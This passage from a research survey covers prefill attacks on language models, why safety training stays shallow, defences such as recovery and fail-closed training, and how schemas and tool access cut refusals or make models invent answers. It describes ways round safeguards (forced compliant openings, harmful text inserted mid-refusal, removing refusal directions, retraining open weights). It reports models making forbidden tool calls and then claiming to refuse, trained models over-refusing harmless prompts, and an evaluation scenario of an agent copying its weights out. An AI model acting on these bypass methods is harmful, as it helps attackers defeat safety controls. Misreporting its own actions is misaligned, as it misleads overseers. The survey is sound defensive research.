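where D is the greatest total distance the parameters can move and α depends on how sensitive the model is to its parameters. If αD is 0.1, a token that had a probability of at least 0.99 before training still has at least 0.96 afterwards.

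Real refusals are much less predictable than this. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, gave to each token of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. They accept that this supports only a "soft" version of their assumption, but argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, which has many ways to say the same thing.

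But the theorem guarantees much less at that level. With αD still at 0.1, a token that starts at 0.5 could fall to 0.35. The slope would be −0.5, which is far from negligible. Training may still affect these later words without making the model safer, for example by teaching it to prefer one polite wording over another.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, avoids this problem by asking how much each token affects the harm done by the reply, however predictable the token is. The setting is reinforcement learning that reduces expected harm while penalising the model for moving away from its base model. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first t tokens. The part of the gradient that comes from position t is

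the average of Cov(hₜ, ∇ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)),

where Cov is the covariance over the possible choices of the token yₜ, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and the average is over replies that the model writes itself.

The covariance is large only if the choice of token changes the expected harm. Suppose the first token determines whether the reply is a refusal, with an expected harm of 0, or compliant, with an expected harm of 0.9. Training then provides a strong signal to change that token's probability. If the reply has begun as a refusal and every likely next token leaves the expected harm at 0, the covariance is zero and training provides no signal to favor one token over another. Young proves that the signal is exactly zero at every position after the harm is settled, and weak where later tokens make only a small difference.

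This proof also relies on idealised assumptions, namely that the measure of harm is fixed and accurate and that the first few tokens completely settle how harmful a reply will be. The second assumption fails in real models. Attacks on them succeed more often as the forced text gets longer, which shows that a model can still refuse after a short opening. However, the average in Young's formula covers only replies that the model writes itself, and a model that nearly always refuses rarely reaches a state where the outcome is still undecided. Young's formula therefore makes Qi and colleagues' point about reinforcement learning precise.

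A model uses the same parameters at every position, so training its first words can also change its later ones. Young shows that such changes are unrelated to harm once the harm is settled, but that follows from the definition of "settled". A model trained to refuse at the start could still become somewhat more likely to stop in the middle of a harmful answer. Measuring KL divergence can't determine whether this happens. As Young notes, researchers would also have to compare how often the trained model and its base model return to a refusal from the same harmful text.

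Young concludes that standard training cannot make alignment deeper, however well it is done. This holds only if the first few tokens determine whether the reply is harmful, which depends on how the model writes its replies. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess the conversation before deciding how to respond. The model diverged from its untrained version throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision and less afterward. This fits Young's formula, under which the training signal should be strongest where the model decides whether to help or refuse. It may also help explain why some reasoning models resist prefills, since they can still be assessing the request when the forced text ends.

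Lyu and colleagues also found that models can give harmful answers even after they have started to refuse. They interrupted refusals at random points with a piece of a harmful answer and let two safety-trained models continue. More than 75% of the attacks produced harmful answers. The models followed the most recent text, so forced tokens can weaken a refusal later in a reply as well as at the start.

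### What the model still represents

The model might comply because the opening makes the request seem harmless. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, looked for signs of this inside four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. A short compliant opening cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate from 100% to 3%.

Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and estimates the chance that the request is harmful. For harmful requests that the model answered under a prefill attack, the average score ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 across the four models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average was 0.975 for these requests, compared with 0.966 for harmful requests refused without a prefill and 0.055 for harmless requests.

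As Kwon points out, the score was guaranteed to stay the same, because a model processes text from left to right and its state at the end of the prompt cannot depend on a prefill that comes later. But the experiment does show that the models complied with requests they had strongly represented as harmful, so a failure to recognise the harm can't explain the compliance.

The harm score still had some influence when the attack was weaker. With a less committal opening, the model refused 41 of 70 requests and complied with 29. In random pairs of one request from each group, the refused one had the higher harm score 63–72% of the time, depending on which layer of the model Kwon used, compared with 50% expected by chance. The sample is small, and the groups may also have differed in topic or severity.

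The probe's scores are a less reliable measure of harmfulness than they appear. They averaged 0.97 for harmful requests from the dataset used to train the probe, but only 0.49 for harmful requests from another dataset. Still, harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, averaged 0.21, so the probe was not simply detecting alarming words.

Zhang and colleagues trained probes to track models' internal state during the reply, where the prefill can affect it. They tested several model families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss. At ordinary tokens in the reply, harmful and harmless conversations became harder to tell apart as the reply got longer. But when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, a probe at that marker classified more than 99.5% of conversations correctly.

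Models therefore keep enough information to recognise a harmful conversation, even far into a harmful reply. But these probes had an easier task than Kwon's, because the model's state could also reflect the harmful text already in the reply.

*J-Anchor* tracks two signals through the forced opening, using a method that links the model's internal state to words. The refusal signal is based on words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the harm signal on words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both weakened as the model processed the opening. By the end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level seen with harmless requests, while the harm signal remained higher. During the rest of the reply, the refusal signal recovered more strongly when an attack failed than when it succeeded.

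This supports Kwon's finding with newer models and a different method. A model can lose its tendency to refuse while still representing the request as harmful.

### The part of the reply that decides the outcome

To find out where refusal fails, Kwon added the "harm direction" to Qwen2.5-1.5B's internal state during attacks using 100 harmful requests. This direction is the pattern of activity that the probe associates with harmful requests. Kwon added it at different positions across the forced opening and the next 18 tokens.

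| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Whole stretch | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| One token at the start of the reply | 9% |

The first half had as much effect as the whole stretch, and the second half had almost none. In another test, the first third was enough.

The "first half" includes the forced opening and about seven tokens the model generated. When Kwon changed only the generated tokens, the model refused at most 3% of requests. Intervening on the first half therefore works mainly by changing how the model represents the forced text.

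Some of the effect also comes from disturbing the model in any way. In a separate test over the whole stretch, random directions raised refusals to an average of 14%. The harm direction, at the same strength, raised them to 48%, still less than half of requests.

Kwon got better results with a more complete change, the difference between the model's average internal state when it was refusing and when it was complying under attack. Adding this difference to the early generated tokens raised refusals to 74% on 100 requests not used to calculate it. A random change of the same strength had no effect. The same procedure raised refusals to 69% in Phi-3-mini, a model from another family. The early part of the reply therefore matters in both models, even though the harm direction alone has little effect on the generated tokens.

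Kwon also replaced the model's whole internal state at the start of the reply with one from a harmful request, which restored refusals to 100%. In a control test, a state from a harmless request did the same, so the replacement had restored refusals just by disrupting the reply. Kwon stopped treating this result as evidence about harm and also withdrew an earlier claim that refusals depend on a feature separate from harm. The remaining results are more credible because they passed tests that others failed, but Kwon designed and ran all of these tests.

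### The same pull in a base model

A forced opening might weaken refusals by suppressing a safety mechanism, or just by giving the model text to continue. A base model can help distinguish between these explanations because it has no safety training to suppress.

Kwon blocked parts of the model's attention, the process by which it draws on earlier tokens when it computes later ones. In one condition, the early generated tokens could not attend to the forced opening. In the control condition, Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt.

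| Model and measure | Attack only | Opening blocked | Other text blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-trained: refusals | 3% | 24% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-trained: harmful content | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base: harmful content | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base: harmful content | 68% | 30% | 66% |

Blocking attention to the opening greatly reduced harmful content in all three models. Blocking attention to other text, or to the opening only later in the reply, made almost no difference. The base models depended on the opening just as the trained model did, so Kwon concludes that the opening works mainly through ordinary text continuation. Qi and colleagues found that forcing base models to begin with a refusal likewise shifted the rest of the reply toward refusal.

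Safety training did make a difference once the opening had less influence. When blocking made the compliant continuation less likely, Kwon found that the share of the lost probability that went to refusal words was 0.24 in the trained model, compared with 0.03 in the base model. The difference could come from a safety mechanism that the opening had been suppressing, or from a learned habit of refusing when nothing else is more likely. Kwon found no sign of a suppressed mechanism in one other part of the network but could not fully separate the two explanations.

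Direct attention to the opening is also only part of the cause. When that attention was blocked, the trained model still failed to refuse 76% of requests. Many of those replies contained no harmful content, but they were incoherent rather than refusals.

Kwon detected refusals by searching for fixed phrases, which could count a harmless evasion as compliance. To check this, Kwon examined 50 of Qwen2.5-1.5B's replies under attack. Of the 48 without a refusal phrase, 45 had harmful content, so the compliance was mostly real.

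A more serious limitation is that Kwon ran the full set of tests on only two small models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. The prefill was less effective on the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, which still refused 24% of requests. Blocking the opening reduced harmful content in that model too, but did not clearly restore refusals. The idea that forced openings work mainly through ordinary continuation would fit the FAR.AI finding that larger models are no safer, because larger models learn to continue text in the same way. But Kwon did not test any models close in size to the largest ones in the FAR.AI study.

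## Can a model be made to recover from a forced opening?

Training can make a model return to a refusal after a harmful prefill. In some models, it has cut the success rate of prefill attacks from about half or more to a few percent. The protection weakens when the forced text is longer than the text used in training or appears elsewhere in the reply. Some of the trained models also refuse many harmless requests. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also steer the output during generation, reject prefills, or check each request with a separate classifier. Someone who runs an open-weight model can switch off these three measures.

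### Training on refusals that start late

Because ordinary safety training has little effect after the first few tokens, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse from partway through a harmful answer:

1. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal.
2. Half the time, they placed the refusal directly after the request. Otherwise, they first inserted between 1 and 100 tokens from the start of the harmful answer.
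3. They trained the model to write the refusal, but not the harmful text before it.
4. They mixed in harmless instructions with the model's own earlier answers, so that it would keep answering those as before.

Many of these examples break off in mid-sentence and turn into a refusal, which ordinary safety training almost never includes.

The extra training cut the success rate of prefills of 5 to 40 tokens from 42–57% to 3–5%. It also helped against an attack it had not included, in which software searches for a string of characters to add to the request. That attack's success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

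In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the same recipe on a copy of Llama 3 8B. Prefills of 10 to 40 tokens succeeded on 69–82% of requests to the original model and 0.6% of requests to the retrained copy.

### Training against the worst insertion

Recovery examples put the harmful text at the start of the reply, but harmful text can also redirect a model in the middle of a refusal. Lyu and colleagues propose "adversarial safety alignment", which trains the model on the insertions most likely to mislead it. Their version works as follows:

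1. Cut a refusal at 32 random points and add the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer after each cut.
2. Score how strongly the current model favours continuing the harmful answer at each point.
3. Train the model to write the refusal from the point with the highest score.

The score compares two averages:

score = average log probability per token of the harmful continuation − average log probability per token of the likeliest refusal,

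where the refusal comes from a list of four short ones. Suppose that after one cut the model gives each harmful token a probability of 0.5 and each refusal token 0.05. The score is ln(0.5/0.05), or 2.3. If the refusal tokens have a probability of 0.25 after another cut, the score there is only 0.7, so the model trains on the first.

The table shows attack success rates for forced text of 25 and 100 tokens. "Insertion" means that the harmful text interrupts a refusal.

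| Model | Training | Prefill, 25 | Prefill, 100 | Insertion, 25 | Insertion, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | Recovery | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | Worst insertion | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Recovery | 1.3% | 29.0% | 18.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Worst insertion | 1.6% | 23.1% | 1.9% | 10.4% |
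| Gemma 2 9B | Recovery | 7.1% | 22.6% | 13.2% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Worst insertion | 13.8% | 29.2% | 0.3% | 6.6% |

Further training on ordinary refusals left Llama 2 highly vulnerable, so the gains come from where the refusals start rather than how many the model sees. Both other methods trained on exactly 50 harmful tokens and did worse against 100. Compared with recovery training, worst-insertion training protected models much better against insertions. Against prefills, it did about as well on the Llama models but worse on Gemma.

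Lyu and colleagues included harmless instructions in the training to preserve the model's abilities, but their main results cover only attack success. They call the method an initial step towards a defence.

### Giving a model several ways to refuse

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) work on the model's internal state instead. In many models, harmful requests produce a recognisable pattern of activity, the "refusal direction". When Coalson and Hong removed this direction from four models, attack success rose to 60–92%. They call such a model "fail-open" because losing one signal is enough to make it comply.

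Their remedy, fail-closed alignment, repeats three steps up to ten times:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing.
2. Remove that direction, and all those found earlier, from the model's internal state.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless ones close to the originals.

Step 2 removes the directions found so far by replacing each internal state h with h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. The model then has to base its refusals on something else. The directions are not removed when people later use the model, so it has several signals that can each lead to a refusal. In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions at once raised attack success only from 0% to 1%.

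Coalson and Hong mainly tested attacks in the user's prompt, but they also prefilled the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer. Across five models, average attack success fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. The 21.7% average includes rates of at most 5.5% for both Gemma 2 models and Qwen2.5 14B, and 83.5–87.5% for Llama 3 8B, which alone accounts for about 17 of the 21.7 points.

In tests by Fang and colleagues, recovery training had brought the same Llama model down to 0.6%. The prefills and scoring differed, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap. Fail-closed training includes no forced harmful text, and Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training on prefills.

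### Needless refusals and lost ability

A model can resist attacks by refusing too much, and AlpacaEval is not designed to measure excessive refusal. Coalson and Hong tested for it with 50 prompts from XSTest that sound dangerous but are harmless. They also used MT-Bench to score conversation quality out of 10.

| Model | Harmless prompts answered: original | Recovery | Fail-closed | Conversation score: original | Recovery | Fail-closed |
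|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72% | 30% | 46% | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 26% | 92% | 6.4 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 40% | 88% | 6.8 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 76% | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94% | 98% | 96% | 7.0 | 4.8 | 7.1 |

Recovery training made three of the five models refuse most of these prompts. Gemma 2 9B kept answering them, but the training lowered the average success rate of six prompt-based attacks on it only from 47.5% to 39.6%. Both Gemma models also lost about 16 points on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests after recovery training, while no model lost as much as one point after fail-closed training.

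The comparison somewhat favours fail-closed alignment, because its training data included 200 other XSTest prompts. The damage from recovery training also seems to depend on how developers train the model. Fang and colleagues' system, which sends apparently harmless requests to its retrained copy of Llama 3 8B, scored 6.39 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.56 for the original model.

### Safety training through the reasoning stage

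A model that assesses a request before answering has another chance to refuse. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained reasoning models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters to make this assessment:

1. The model first learns from 100 examples in which the reasoning identifies the harmful intent and the answer declines and suggests something safe.
2. In reinforcement learning, GPT-4o scores whether the reasoning identifies the risk, whether the reasoning and the answer are free of harmful content, whether they agree, and whether the answer is useful.
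3. The model also practises mathematics, coding and other tasks, and the training software removes the part of each safety update that would make it worse at them.

An update is a direction in which to move the model's parameters. If the safety update s and the reasoning update r point in partly opposite directions, so that s·r is negative, the software replaces s with

s − (s·r / |r|²) r.

For example, if r is (1, 0) and s is (−1, 2), the corrected safety update is (0, 2), which no longer opposes r. The correction prevents a loss only to a first approximation, because real updates are not infinitely small.

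In a seven-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful test questions that received safe reasoning rose from 24.6% to 77.9%, and the share that received safe answers rose from 71.8% to 98.9%. The model's average score on five ability tests fell only slightly, from 65.5% to 64.8%, though its score on one coding test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. In the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, safe reasoning rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, and the MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

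Needless refusals were the larger drawback. Across three sets of harmless prompts, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. When the training also included harmless prompts that look dangerous, the rate dropped to 22.3%, but the average share of attacks the model resisted also fell, from 99.0% to 96.1%. The near-perfect safety scores in the main comparison match those of the version that refused almost half of the harmless prompts.

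*ShallowDefend* describes a simpler approach, in which the model writes a short assessment, then a label such as COMPLY or REFUSE, and then its reply. In one version, the model earns a reward if it gives a reply and its label correctly reflects whether the conversation is known to be harmful, so no other model has to judge the answer. Against attacks spread over several turns, the average rate of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Needless refusals on XSTest also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

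Neither project tested prefills, so this evidence is indirect. The FAR.AI tests suggest that reasoning helps when the model can still assess the request after the forced text ends. An attacker who controls the output tokens can try to prevent that assessment by writing the reasoning too, or by leaving it empty.

### Forced tokens as protection

A forced opening can also protect a model, through the same effect that makes a harmful opening dangerous. Qi and colleagues made base models look almost safe by forcing them to begin with a refusal. In *ShallowDefend*, forcing the label REFUSE produced a safe reply every time, even before training. Overwriting the label with COMPLY could also push the model towards complying, so an attacker who can write the label gains some of the same control.

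A short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning stage should work the same way, without settling the outcome in advance. In the earlier example, the odds of compliance to refusal were 100 to 1 after a compliant opening. If a reminder were 1,000 times as likely in a reply that ends in refusal as in one that ends in compliance, adding it would change the odds to 1 to 10. But Lyu and colleagues found that models tend to follow the most recent text, so harmful text forced in after the reminder could cancel its effect.

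A service that forced a refusal every time would be useless, so it has to decide when to step in. The system by Fang and colleagues uses a small classifier, or gate, that reads the model's internal state and sends each input along one of three routes:

- If the input looks clearly harmful, the system returns a fixed refusal.
- If it looks clearly harmless, the retrained copy of the model answers.
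- If the gate is unsure, the original model and the copy generate the answer together.

On the third route, the system compares the two models' next-token distributions at every step. If they differ sharply, it takes the copy's most likely token. Otherwise, it averages their probabilities over a set of tokens that both rank highly. This amounts to a mask that changes with the two models' predictions instead of following a grammar.

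With Llama 3 8B, prefill attacks succeeded on 3–6% of requests to the full system and 0.6% of requests to the retrained copy by itself, probably because the original model still has some influence on the system's third route. The full system did better against attacks in the prompt. One such attack, which hides the request inside layers of fiction, succeeded 6.6% of the time against the copy and never against the full system.

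The gate often classified prefilled attacks as harmless, so a prefill can mislead a defence that reads it. When Fang and colleagues removed the protection from either the second or the third route, prefill attacks succeeded on 36–44% of requests.

### Rejecting prefills and checking the request

A company that controls the interface can refuse to accept prefills. Anthropic has done this since Claude Opus 4.6, according to its documentation. Customers can't choose the first words of these models' replies, so they can't use this attack, regardless of how the models would respond to it.

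Customers can still write assistant messages for earlier turns. The model then starts a new turn after them, which probably makes recovery easier, as it did in Tsui's tests. But earlier turns can influence a model too. *ShallowDefend* reports that untrained models had low rates of safe replies when an attack was spread over a conversation.

A separate classifier can also check the request before the model answers. If it reads only the request, a prefill cannot change its result, because the prefill is in the model's turn. Kwon's probe at the end of the prompt was unaffected for a similar reason.

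A classifier's verdict can be wrong even if the prefill doesn't change it. Suppose a classifier blocks 95% of harmful requests, and a prefill succeeds on 80% of those that get through. The attack then works on 4% of all harmful requests. An attacker can raise that rate by disguising the request to get past the classifier and then using a prefill.

### Models that anyone can run

Someone who runs open weights can bypass all of these outside controls. They can leave out the classifier, use software that accepts prefills, delete or overwrite a safety reminder, and ignore a second model's suggestions. Only the effects of training come with the weights, and in their 2026 tests Coalson and Hong found that several earlier training defences for open-weight models were still vulnerable to some attacks.

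Anyone with a copy of the model can also train it again. Qi and colleagues found that further training on harmful examples could still make their recovery-trained model produce harmful answers, although attacks succeeded less often in several cases. They also tested a training rule that limits changes to the probabilities of the first five output tokens. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 4.6% of requests with the rule and 88.9% without it. The rule could protect a company that lets customers train models on its servers, but someone training a downloaded model has no reason to apply it.

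Training can at least make the protection harder to remove. Coalson and Hong switched off the neurons that seemed most important for safety in four models. Attacks then succeeded at least 85% of the time on three of the original models, while accuracy on ordinary tasks dropped by less than 8%. After fail-closed training, attack success passed 85% only when accuracy had dropped by about 19%.

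## Do ordinary output schemas weaken safety as well?

An ordinary schema can remove a safe response without anyone intending it. If no valid output means "I can't help with that", "I don't know" or "none of these", masking gives those responses zero probability, and the model has to give one of the remaining answers. Most of the available experiments changed only the prompt, by asking for a format or offering tools. That alone made many models refuse less often, and it made at least one strong model invent answers. Few results show how much masking adds to these effects.

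### Where the refusals go

Suppose a pharmacy's software asks a model whether a patient can safely combine two medicines, and reads the answer from a required "safe" field that must be "yes" or "no". The patient's record is incomplete, so without a mask the model declines in prose 95% of the time. It writes `{"safe": "yes"}` 3% of the time and `{"safe": "no"}` 2%.

The two valid outputs have a total probability of 0.05, so under the mask "yes" gets 0.03/0.05, or 60%, and "no" gets 40%. The software always receives a definite answer, with no sign that the model would normally have declined. Correcting the skew from masking wouldn't help, because the target distribution also excludes invalid outputs and gives the same percentages. Rejection sampling would give the same percentages too, but it would need 20 tries on average, which might alert the developer.

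Now suppose that the developer allows a third value, "declined". The result depends on whether the model uses it.

| Schema and model | "yes" | "no" | "declined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "declined" option | 60% | 40% | – |
| Option added, and the model uses it whenever it would decline | 3% | 2% | 95% |
| Option added, but the model uses it 1% of the time and declines in prose 94% of the time | 50% | 33% | 17% |

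In the last row, the mask still removes nearly all the refusals. Because it works on tokens, blocking a refusal in prose doesn't transfer that refusal's probability to a value with the same meaning. The forced brace may reduce refusals further, since it starts the reply as an answer, much as a prefilled opening does.

### Invented values in required fields

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested 13 models on questions that the supplied material could not answer. One set of 40 items showed social-media posts with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, and asked how people had reacted, so any definite answer was invented. The study requested answers in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient_evidence" or an empty value in every field, and in JSON with required fields that allowed neither. The table shows how often six of the models invented a reaction.

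| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

No other model changed as much as GPT-5.5. The nine open-weight models already invented a reaction in 65–100% of their prose answers, so the required fields could add little. Haiku did better with required fields than in prose, because it refused to fill them in and explained why.

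Usman only asked the GPT and Claude models for JSON and did not mask their output, so GPT-5.5's change came from the request. Haiku was also free to ignore the format. A strict mask would have prevented Haiku's explanation, but Usman did not test what Haiku would have written instead.

A separate test on five open-weight models did use a mask. The models invented a reaction in 98–100% of outputs when the grammar included no alternative to inventing one, and in 100% when it included one. In about 200 outputs where the alternative was available, the models never used it for the sentiment, the main themes or the sample reaction. They used it 12 times for the level of controversy, typically after inventing everything else. This resembles the last row of the pharmacy example, where the model has the option but hardly uses it.

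These five models already invented reactions in at least 82% of prose answers and 98% of JSON answers without a mask, so the test can't show how much the mask contributes. Measuring that would require a model that normally admits it doesn't know, tested on the same prompt with and without a mask. There are good arguments that masking can make a model invent an answer when it would otherwise have admitted it didn't know, but this evidence doesn't measure that effect.

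The type of field also matters. In a second set of items, Usman gave models support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 filled in the customer's sentiment, which had to come from a fixed list, in all 20 trials. It never invented the required quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. The three Claude models invented nothing in any format, even though Sonnet had invented reactions to 90% or more of the posts. Given the transcript, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every field correctly, so their refusals did not come from general caution about forms.

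Instructions may not solve the problem. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to report missing data. When the fields were required, these instructions made no difference to four of the models, including GPT-5.5, though Phi-4 stopped inventing reactions altogether and left the fields empty. This part had only ten trials per model. The exact rates in the study are less reliable than GPT-5.5's very large change, because one researcher did all the work, the items were artificial, and a language model judged the prose answers while code checked the JSON.

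*ExtractBench* (2026) tests extraction from real documents, comparing a schema given only in the prompt with the enforced schema modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. With the prompt alone, a struggling model could skip a field or leave it empty and still get the rest right. Accuracy sometimes fell in the enforced modes, but that doesn't necessarily mean the models invented the missing values.

### Refusals when tools are available

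Tool calling also imposes a structure, usually through a list of tools in the prompt.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models matched harmful requests in plain chat and with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Command R 7B, which had the lowest rate, called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. Adding safety rules to the system prompt reduced the rate of unsafe tool calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

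*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tests which part of the prompt matters by adding the parts one at a time. The table shows the share of harmful requests that five of the paper's eight open-weight models refused.

| Model | Plain chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in prose | Told to call the tool |
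|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference. Showing it the tools reduced refusals in all eight models, even with an instruction to reply in prose, and accounted for 35–88% of the total drop. That condition still included a conflicting instruction to call tools, and the share was 23–62% without that instruction. A language model judged the chat replies, while software looked for the harmful tool call in the other conditions, so part of the gap may come from the difference in scoring.

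The format of tool descriptions may be part of why a model refuses fewer harmful requests as an agent than in chat. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Specifications Matter* that Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat and 3% as an agent. They also scored requests by how strongly the model's internal state pointed in the refusal direction. In a random pair of one harmful and one harmless request, the harmful one scored higher 93% of the time in chat and 74% with tools described in JSON schemas. Rewriting the same descriptions as plain text raised the 74% to 89%, while replacing their words with nonsense but keeping the schema format raised it only to 78%.

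Pan and colleagues used this result to build a safeguard. The model first reads plain-text descriptions of the tools and judges whether the request is safe. If it finds the request unsafe, the software blocks the tools and prefills the start of a refusal. Across four models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. With JSON schemas in the first step instead, the rate reached 45.0%, so the plain text accounts for about half of the gain. These tests put the schemas in the model's input and used no mask.

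In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models from different companies and found that all of them sometimes declined a request in the final text after already making the forbidden tool call. With a safety reminder in the system prompt, 219 such cases remained among several thousand runs. Most of their scenarios were deliberate attacks, but *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports the same behaviour in open-weight models given plain harmful requests. A safety test that checks only the final text would count these cases as refusals.

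### Forced tool calls

In all of these tool experiments, the model could still reply in text. Forced tool choice removes that option, so the model can refuse only within the tool's arguments. It also leaves the model little room to assess the request before calling the tool, but the loss on mathematics in *Capacity, Not Format* can't show whether that makes refusals rarer.

Cartagena and Teixeira cite earlier attacks in which forced function calls produced harmful results from older models more than 90% of the time. Because those attacks were designed to break the models, the figure is weak evidence of how often forced calls cause harm in ordinary applications. Measuring that would require keeping the request and the tools the same and changing only whether the call is optional.

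Anthropic dropped forced tool calls from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving a reason in its release notes, so the change is not evidence that the company found a safety problem.

### Questions with no acceptable answer

Multiple-choice questions restrict the answer in the same way if none of the options is acceptable. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with harmful questions whose options were all harmful. Adding an option to refuse reduced the rate of unsafe answers from 34.3% to 1.3% for GPT-4o, but only from 70.0% to 64.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama chose the new option 2% of the time and refused in its own words 33.3% of the time. It could do so because only the prompt restricted its choice. A mask that allowed only the listed options would have prevented refusals in its own words.

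The same arithmetic applies to questionnaires about a model's opinions or values. If a model would answer "it depends" 95 times in 100, a score based only on "agree" and "disagree" reflects only the other five answers. Chen and colleagues measured unsafe answers, so their results don't show how much forced choice changes a model's apparent opinions.

But a schema doesn't always change a decision. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tests whether emotional stories sway eight models deciding whether to approve or deny requests. The stories shifted decisions by −0.5% with a JSON schema and −0.8% in free text, a negligible difference over 5,760 runs. One likely reason is that "approve" and "deny" already covered the answers the models would have given without the schema.

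### How OpenAI and Anthropic handle refusals

Both companies let a safety refusal override the schema, so the developer's software has to be able to detect one. According to OpenAI's guide, the refusal arrives in a separate field, which the software should check before reading the JSON.

Anthropic marks the response with the stop reason "refusal" and warns that the text may not match the schema. The response still has a success status code, so monitoring based on error rates will miss refusals, and Anthropic advises developers to track them separately. Its guide also warns that a schema field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. Developers who add a reasoning field to improve accuracy therefore need to check whether it causes refusals.

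These rules allow a refusal to be returned if the model produces one. They don't show whether a model refuses as often with a schema as in plain chat. Testing that would require comparing the two on the same requests.

The refusal path is also meant for safety refusals, and a model that lacks the information may not use it. OpenAI covers this problem separately in its guide, warning that the model will always try to follow the schema and may make up values when the input is unrelated to the schema. It suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values or a set sentence in such cases. OpenAI's structured outputs require every field to be present, so a developer has to explicitly allow null for any field the model may leave blank.

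When someone runs an open-weight model with their own masking software, the model has no refusal path unless that person builds one into the grammar. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) shows that people can also misuse grammars to obtain harmful output.

For ordinary applications, the easiest precaution is to include an "unknown" or "declined" option in each fixed list and explain it in the prompt. Developers should then test the schema on inputs that have no good answer, because the smaller models in Usman's and Chen's experiments often ignored that option.

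## Can models tell that text was prefilled, and what does that do to safety tests?

Some models can tell that text was prefilled, at least when asked directly. Recent Claude models often identify text researchers have inserted into their turns but rarely mention it unprompted, and several other models detect almost none of it. This matters for safety tests that insert harmful text, either as a prefill or as whole earlier turns in the model's name, without using masks or format instructions. A model that recognises that it didn't write the text may behave better than it would after misbehaving on its own.

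### Why evaluators prefill harmful behaviour

Evaluators often want to know what a model does after something has gone wrong, such as when an AI agent has started copying its own parameters to an outside server. If the model does this on its own only once in 10,000 runs, collecting 500 examples would take about five million runs. It is much quicker to write the beginning of such a run, insert it as the model's own work and see whether the model continues.

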